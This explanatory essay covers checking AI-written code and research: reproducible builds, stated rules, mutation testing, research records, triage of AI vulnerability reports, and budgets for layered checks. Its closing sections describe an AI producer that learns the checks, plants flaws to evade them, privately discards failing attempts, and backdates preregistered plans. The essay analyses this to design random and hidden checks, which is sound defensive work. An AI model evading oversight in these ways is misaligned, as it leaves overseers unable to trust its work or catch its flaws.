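People usually review source code but run a compiled program, which someone could have altered during or after compilation. A build is reproducible if everyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools and settings gets an identical file. Builds often differ for trivial reasons, such as a compilation time stored in the file, and developers have to remove these differences first. Outsiders can then compile the program themselves and compare the result with the published file.

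A match confirms that the published program came from that source code and those tools. It doesn't show that either is sound. For example, a log filter with the wrong comparison would still reproduce perfectly. The outsiders also have to build from the code that people reviewed. In the 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a compression package for Linux, the attacker put part of the malicious code in the release archive but not in the public repository. Anyone who rebuilt the program from that archive would have got a match that included the malicious code.

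A compiler can also introduce flaws. In 1984, Ken Thompson described how a compiler could insert a hidden flaw into another program and into every new copy of itself, while its own source code looked clean. Everyone who used that compiler would get the same flawed file, so their builds would match.

David A. Wheeler's diverse double-compiling can expose this using a second, unrelated compiler. The checker compiles the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The resulting compiler should behave as the source code specifies, even though its machine code differs from the suspect's. The checker then uses this new compiler to compile the same source code again. If the suspect was faithfully built from its own source code, the final file should match the suspect exactly, because two compilers that behave identically produce the same output from the same input.

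The second compiler can be slow and have ordinary bugs, as long as it compiles this one program correctly and doesn't contain the same hidden behaviour. An adversary would therefore have to corrupt both compilers. The method works only if compilation gives the same output every time. Somebody also still has to read the suspect compiler's source code, since a compiler with openly malicious source code would pass the check.

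### Stating the rules that code should follow

A matching file is little help if nobody knows what the source code is supposed to do. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work. The filter's missing end point is one such bug. Anthropic's researchers tested whether models find these bugs more easily when someone states the rule.

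The test used 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026, according to Help Net Security. Nine came from the database SQLite, eight from an image library and four from compression software. Claude Mythos 5 received the unrepaired code and tried to find inputs that exposed the bug. It could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each of three runs, and it succeeded if any input gave different results before and after the repair.

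With only the source code, an agent's code review found 11 of the 21 bugs. Informal correctness proofs, which no proof kernel checks, found eight. When the researchers supplied the rule each bug broke, code review found 20 and informal proofs found all 21. Model-assisted fuzzing found none without the rule and one with it.

This supports requiring producers to state the rules their code follows, because without them the model missed about half of the bugs. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because the researchers knew where each bug was and supplied exactly the rule it broke. A producer might deliver fifty rules, most of which the code obeys, and the checker would have to test each one. The scoring also didn't penalize inputs that exposed nothing, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

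Newer models depend less on being given the rule. Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the bugs from source code alone. It may have remembered some of them, since recent models recognised most of the bugs disclosed through 2024 without seeing any code. Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine bugs that no model recognised. But memory doesn't explain why stating the rule helped, because Mythos 5 was tested on the same bugs with and without the rule.

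A dishonest producer can leave out the relevant rule. For example, whoever wrote the log filter could promise only that every entry it returns is in the log, which is also true of the flawed filter. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a method that makes a model write down its assumptions about the code and then tests those assumptions on generated inputs. These tests can catch a false rule, but they can't detect that a rule was left out.

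The checker should therefore get some of the rules from another source, ideally the person who asked for the work. A separate model can also infer them. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that works out rules from the code and documentation of Python software, then searches for inputs that break them. 56% of its bug reports were valid, and so were 86% of the 21 it ranked highest. Anthropic had three experts check reports from this agent, and the checking took about an hour per bug.

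Reports from AI reviewers also need evidence, or someone else has to do the checking. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source projects, and outside security firms had reviewed only 1,900 of them, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. About 91% of the reviewed candidates were real, but there weren't enough people to check the rest. When a report includes an input that triggers the flaw, as in the 21-bug test, a program can do much of the checking.

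### Tests that avoid the flaw

Producers often deliver tests with their code. For the log filter, these might include fifty entries stamped before, during and after the period, but none at exactly 17:00:00, the end time. The filter passes all fifty tests, which run every line of its code. The list of passed tests would look the same whether the producer left out the end time by accident or on purpose.

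Mutation testing can reveal the gap. A tool makes many small changes to the code, one at a time, and reruns the tests after each. When it replaces *before* with *at or before* in the filter's comparison, all fifty tests still pass, so none of them checks what happens at the end time. The checker can spot this without knowing which version is right, and can ask the investigator. The method requires one run of the tests for each change, and it raises some false alarms when a change doesn't affect what the code does.

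In *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, Regehr and Livinskii used planted flaws to test Alive2, a checker that tries to prove that a compiler hasn't changed what a function does while making it faster. False alarms are fairly easy to find, because people can inspect each error Alive2 reports. To find missed errors, Regehr and Livinskii needed pairs of functions that Alive2 should reject, but the compiler made too few mistakes to supply them. They generated random functions, altered each one slightly, and kept the pairs in which the original and altered versions gave different results when run. If Alive2 accepted such a pair, it had a defect.

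Tests also need correct answers to compare results against. *Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) discusses a bug in a Rust library for finding patterns in text, which another programmer's test generator had missed because it had no such answers. matklad wrote a new generator that found that bug and another one, but admits that knowing what to look for makes this weak evidence. The more useful advice is to design systems so that testers have something to compare results with. For example, developers at the database company TigerBeetle made internal time stamps visible to outside testers to make bugs easier to find.

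Even good tests cover only a sample of the inputs, so *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* argues for correctness proofs instead.

### Records that let a checker rerun research

Readers of an empirical paper didn't see the runs that produced its results, so to check those results they need records of what the researchers did.

| Record | What the checker can do | What stays uncertain |
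|---|---|---|
| Code | Compare what the program does with what the paper describes | Whether the data are genuine |
| Data | Recompute the results and try other reasonable analyses | Whether someone removed or altered data beforehand |
| Seeds, the starting numbers for a program's random choices | Repeat a run with the same random choices, so that chance is a less likely reason for a mismatch | Whether other seeds give similar results |
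| Run logs | Count the attempts, including those missing from the paper | Whether the log is complete |
| Preregistered analysis, a plan filed before the results exist | Run the promised analysis and see whether the paper switched to another | Whether the plan really came first |

AI research systems often come with code but not the records needed to reproduce a run. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that carry out at least part of the research process, mostly in computing. Of these, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% reported any method for checking that their findings were new. The release figures are more reliable than the novelty figure because the people classifying the systems agreed less often about novelty.

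Nine of the 24 systems went furthest in acting on their own results without human direction. Ding and colleagues judged that seven of these only reran their procedures mechanically. Just one had outside validation within the loop, and it predates language-model agents. Automated research can avoid these weaknesses. The "Robot Scientist" programme of the 2000s, which studied yeast genetics, recorded its hypotheses and their origins in machine-readable form.

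Good records can also change what researchers aim for. In a theoretical model by You and colleagues, a check costs *c* and its evidence has decisiveness κ (kappa), a number between 0 and 1. The effective cost of settling a claim is *c*/κ. If *R* claims arrive each month and reviewers have capacity *B*, the share they can verify is

*q* = *B* / (*R* × *c*/κ), up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose reviewers have 1,000 hours a month for 500 papers, and each check takes ten hours and is conclusive half the time. They can verify 10% of the papers and have to judge the rest by appearance. If better records cut each check to two hours and make it always conclusive, the reviewers can verify all 500.

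Authors in the model divide their effort between being right and looking right. They put no effort into being right if (1 − *q*) times the return on looking right is at least the return on their first bit of real effort. This is a reason to demand records even from honest authors, since the same rule applies to their competitors. But the model assumes that verification reveals a paper's true value, so it leaves out forged records.

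### Judging work that offers nothing to rerun

A research proposal has no results to reproduce, so the checker has to rely on judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test has 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, and it uses only scores that researchers gave with strong confidence.

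Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost every model's score was statistically close to guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, so a model can be very good at other work and still judge proposals poorly.

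With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so small differences between models may be luck. Fable 5 also scored higher, at 69%, on a set of 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different questions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. More fundamentally, the test measures agreement with researchers' preferences, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. The researchers themselves agreed only 53% of the time before the discussions. The test is therefore a shaky way to rank models, but it is still a good reason not to accept a proposal just because a model picked it.

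Asking a model to be stricter doesn't solve the problem. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests models on machine-learning proposals. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, approved all the sound proposals but recognised only 5.4% of those that experts considered unsound. When told to judge more aggressively, it recognised 55.6% of the unsound proposals but rejected about a quarter of the sound ones.

How finished the work looks can also be misleading. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) used AI in three ways on one problem in economic theory. The most polished result came from a single model, with no numerical check or second opinion. When a second model tried to refute the first one's work, the pair caught three false claims. The output of a larger team of agents looked the least finished because it marked every unproven step. This is one person's experience with one problem, but it suggests that a checker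 shouldn't penalise work for listing its own gaps.

### Forged records, selected runs and weaker claims

A producer that can write a research paper can also write a log of experiments that never took place. Repeating some of the runs can expose this, provided the checker chooses them after delivery. If half of 100 runs are fabricated and the checker repeats five, the chance of picking at least one fabricated run is about 97%, but it falls to 5% if only one run is fabricated. It is safer to have the computing platform write the log where the producer can't edit it. A log of laboratory measurements is harder to check, because repeating them may take months.

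Choosing which results to report can mislead a checker even when every record is genuine. Suppose a new training method has no effect, and random variation gives its test scores a standard deviation of one point. The best of 20 runs will be about 1.9 points above average. If the producer reports only that run and supplies its seed, the checker can reproduce the score exactly and still wrongly conclude that the method works. Rerunning the method with seeds the checker chooses would probably show that the improvement isn't real.

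Preregistration limits this kind of selection, but AI agents make it easier to evade. An agent could finish a computer experiment in minutes, look at the result and then file a plan that predicts it. The checker can prevent this by requiring the plan before giving the agent the data, or by withholding some data for a final test. Neither safeguard works if the agent can get the same data elsewhere.

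The hardest check to automate is whether true evidence supports as much as the producer claims. *From Formulation to Articulation* (Tian and Narayanan, 2026) discusses theorems in information theory that researchers prove by reducing them to a finite calculation. A certificate may establish the calculation beyond doubt, but the theorem remains provisional until someone checks the reduction, because a reader can trust the result only as far as its weakest necessary part. Tian and Narayanan therefore want papers to rate the reasoning and the calculation separately. Their scale for reasoning runs from no complete check to a formal proof, and their scale for calculations runs from ordinary numerical evidence to a certificate that someone else has replayed.

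A checker can apply this to other work by asking the producer to list every claim next to its evidence. For the log filter, the claim "returns every entry from the period" would appear next to fifty passed tests, none of which checks an entry at the end time. A program can confirm that the tests passed, but someone has to notice that they aren't enough to support "every entry".

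## Combining the measures under a fixed budget

A company that depends on the log filter will probably want several checks, because each one leaves gaps. Its money and staff are limited, so it has to decide which checks to pay for and who will handle the alarms.

### When a second check helps

Suppose a set of tests and an AI reviewer each catch 90% of flaws. If their misses are independent, the miss rates multiply (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so together they catch 99%.

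Now suppose that 80 of the 1,000 flaws are of a kind that neither check can detect. Each check still catches 90% on its own. But of the 100 flaws that the tests miss, the reviewer can catch at most 20, so the combined detection rate is only about 92%. In general,

P(both miss) = P(tests miss) × P(reviewer misses, given that the tests missed).

A company deciding whether to pay for the reviewer should therefore measure the reviewer's detection rate on flaws that the tests miss. It can plant flaws, run the tests and give the reviewer only the ones the tests missed.

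Combining two checks also changes the rate of false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 1% of sound work, independently of the other, and the company investigates anything that either flags, the combined rate is about 2%. Investigating only what both flag cuts the rate to 0.01%, but detection falls to 81% if the checks' misses are also independent.

AI systems that search for vulnerabilities can have different blind spots, so empty results from two of them can be weak evidence that none remain. The data transfer program curl is an example. In August 2026 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos could find no more vulnerabilities in it and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. Fort (2026) reports in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that his company, AISLE, then ran its own AI system on the code and produced 29 reports.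 Within days, curl's security team had confirmed six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Fort is advertising a product, but curl's developers made the judgements.

### Why most alarms can be false

Say one change in 1,000 is flawed, and a check catches 90% of flawed changes and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. Among 100,000 changes, 100 are flawed and the check flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 sound changes. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are real. With *b* as the share of changes that are flawed, *d* as the detection rate and *a* as the false-alarm rate,

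P(flawed, given an alarm) = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*a*).

If one change in ten were flawed, about 91% of the same check's alarms would be real. The share of alarms that are real therefore depends on how common flaws are in the work a checker examines, as well as on the checker.

If a person needs half an hour to investigate each alarm, the 1,089 alarms take about 545 hours, or six hours for every real flaw. The company can reduce this time by requiring each alarm to come with a reproducing input, on which the program supposedly gives the wrong result. For the log filter, this could be an entry stamped 17:00:00 and the claim that a search ending at that time should return it. A computer runs that search and discards the alarm if the filter returns the entry.

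Suppose the check can supply a working input for 80 of the 90 real flaws, and five false alarms also pass because they misstate what the program should do. People then investigate 85 alarms in about 43 hours, and 94% of those alarms are real. However, detection falls from 90% to 80%. Investigating the 1,004 discarded alarms would recover the other ten flaws, but would take about 50 hours per flaw recovered.

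### Human triage as the limiting cost

Triage means deciding which reports are real and which deserve attention first. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement of 8 October that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Anthropic then had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software and had manually reviewed about 6,000. By 2 November, it had 37,966 candidates, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them (Anthropic, 2026). Since May, the firms had reviewed about 4,500 more candidates, while the models had added almost 15,000.

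Anthropic's response was OSS Scanner, a free service that scans a project only when its maintainers ask and sends them the reports without human review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes a trial in which testers assessed 97 findings rated high or critical. One was invalid, and 11 were genuine but duplicated other findings or known issues. An engineer at OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, said that a report with a working exploit is nearly all an engineer needs, because the engineer can verify it immediately.

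curl's experience was less favourable. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports receiving 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one e-mail, each with a reproducing input. Anthropic had rated one as medium severity and the rest as low.

| Verdict of curl's maintainers | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The fix proposed in the last row's report would have replaced correct code with code containing the vulnerability the report described. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but "way too eager" to call the findings vulnerabilities. They were also too long, and most of the fixes still took human work. Two weeks after the e-mail, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed. If later scans produce equally trivial results, he may reconsider taking part.

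An input that reproduces a reported bug can show whether the program misbehaves, but not whether the misbehavior matters. Better reports may even make more work for maintainers, who can't dismiss them at a glance. *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a change around March from "stupid AI slop reports" to "high quality chaos".

Critics think such results undermine Anthropic's claims. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counts 217 fixed vulnerabilities in Anthropic's public ledger, only 15 more than in September, compared with 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. He argues that OSS Scanner shifts validation work to maintainers, and he doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier had already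 complained that almost nothing was patched and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details.

Anthropic's own count of patched vulnerabilities on the same date is 629. In a Project Glasswing report that SecurityWeek quoted earlier in the year, Anthropic wrote that it was probably missing some patches because projects don't always announce them. It also wrote that its findings were adding to an already overloaded system. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the 94.2% includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers won't fix.

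The two sides disagree less about the facts than they seem to. Of curl's 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real bug, which is close to Anthropic's figure, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. So Anthropic has good evidence that its models seldom invent bugs, and the critics are right that much of the remaining work falls on maintainers. The small number of patches is weak evidence about whether the findings are real, because the same overloaded maintainers write the patches. curl is also probably an unfavourable case, because so many people have searched its code and its maintainers had recently raised their threshold for calling something a vulnerability.

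People still need to make some of the decisions involved in checking AI's work. For example, curl's maintainers chose their threshold based on what they consider worth protecting, and another AI reviewer couldn't have settled that by reading the code. Monperrus, who worked on the N-version experiment with coding agents, is right that AI produces work far faster than people can read it, but he goes too far in concluding that people shouldn't check it at all.

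People can make some of these decisions in advance. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, had projects approve a threat model (a description of which attacks matter) before scanning. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* reports that this made scans about a fifth cheaper and spared maintainers findings outside the model.

### A worked budget for the log-filter tool

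Suppose the tool that contains the log filter receives 1,000 AI-written changes a year, and about 20 of them have a flaw that could hide an entry from an investigator. The company has $12,000 a year for checking, and each alarm that reaches a person costs $50. The costs and detection rates here are illustrative.

| Check, from cheap to expensive | Yearly cost | Flaws reaching it | Flaws caught | Cost per flaw caught |
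|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type rules and automatic tests | $500 | 20 | 10 (50%) | $50 |
| AI review with a reproducing input for each alarm | $1,500 | 10 | 4 (40%) | $375 |
| Comparison with two other models' versions | $4,000 | 6 | 3 (50%) | $1,333 |
| Machine-checked proof of the code that selects entries | $6,000 | 3 | 1.8 (60%) | $3,333 |
| **Total** | **$12,000** | | **18.8 (94%)** | |

Each percentage applies only to flaws that got past the earlier checks, so the table doesn't assume the checks are independent. The producer handles failed tests without human help. The AI review costs $1,000 to run and raises ten alarms, six of them false. The comparison costs $2,500 and raises 30 alarms, 27 of them false. The proof covers the code that contains two of the three remaining flaws. The approved specification has a 10% chance of allowing each of those two, so the proof catches 2 × 0.9 = 1.8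 flaws on average.

That leaves an average of 1.2 flaws a year, and about a 70% chance of at least one. Running the cheap checks first removes many flaws before anyone spends time on them, and it also shows when to stop adding checks. The proof costs $3,333 for each flaw it catches, so it is worth buying only if a missed flaw would cost the company more than that.

The company could instead spend the last $6,000 paying someone to read 100 randomly chosen changes at $60 each. If the reader notices two-thirds of the flaws in those changes, they would catch an expected 3 × 0.1 × 2/3 = 0.2 flaws, at a cost of $30,000 per flaw. The cost per flaw is high because only three of the 1,000 changes are still flawed.

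### A producer that knows the checks

Now suppose that the producer knows which checks the company uses and chooses its 20 flaws to avoid them. The tests might then catch 5% instead of 50%, and the AI review and the comparison 10% each. The proof catches nothing, because the producer puts no flaws in the code it covers. The number of flaws left is

20 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 15.4.

The company spends almost the same amount, but about 15 flaws get through instead of one. Its records may look better, since the checks find about five flaws in the year instead of 19. Planting ordinary flaws to test the checks wouldn't reveal the problem. The planted flaws have to come from someone who knows the checks as well as the producer does.

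Knowing the checks helps the producer most if it can run them itself. With its own copies of the tests and the reviewer, it can privately discard failed attempts and submit only one that passes, so only the checks it can't run expose it to the cost model's penalty *L*. A model in training can end up in a similar position without planning to deceive.

### Random and undisclosed checks

A check can stay useful after the producer learns the method if it depends on a random choice made after delivery, as the matrix check does. Suppose the company has ten checks, each of which reliably catches a different kind of flaw, and its budget covers two per change. If it always runs the same two, a producer who knows which ones can get all 20 flaws through. If it picks two at random after each change is delivered, every flaw has a 20% chance of being caught. It then catches four of the 20 on average, and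 the chance that all 20 get through is about 1%.

This works well against a producer that needs many flaws to succeed, especially if the company re-examines all of that producer's earlier work after finding one flaw. But a producer that needs only one flaw still succeeds 80% of the time.

Keeping a check secret can also help, but it helps less the more the check is used. Each rejection gives the producer a hint about what the check tests, and a model trained on the verdicts can learn to pass the check without seeing it. The company can slow this by replacing hidden checks regularly and keeping their results out of training.

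Secrecy is also a drawback when flaws are accidental, because an honest producer can't use a hidden test to correct its work before delivery. A sensible arrangement is to publish the ordinary tests and hold back a second set based on the same specification. A large difference between the two pass rates would suggest that the producer has fitted its work to the published tests.

### When one missed flaw costs too much

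If the company samples a share *s* of changes for inspection and an inspection catches a flaw with probability *d*, a single flaw gets through with probability 1 − *sd*. Inspecting a fifth of the changes leaves at least an 80% chance of missing the flaw. To get that chance below 1%, the company would have to inspect more than 99% of changes, even if inspections never missed anything.

The size of the loss determines whether this is worth paying for. After the first three checks in the budget, three changes in 1,000 are still flawed. Reading one of them costs $60 and catches a flaw two-thirds of the time, so it prevents an expected loss of

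0.003 × 2/3 × (loss from one missed flaw).

If a missed flaw costs $2,000, this comes to $4, and reading isn't worth the money. If a missed flaw costs $10 million, it comes to $20,000, and the company should read every change. Reading a random fifth of the changes doesn't make sense in either case as a way to catch accidental flaws, though it can help to estimate how common they are or deter a producer that has something to lose. Deterrence helps little when the first flaw to get through does irreversible damage.

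A reviewer who read every change would still miss a third of the remaining flaws. When leaving out one entry could hide the only one that matters, the company can do better by checking the filter's output on every search. With the certificate for a sorted log, these checks use almost none of the budget, and they work even if the producer knows about them.
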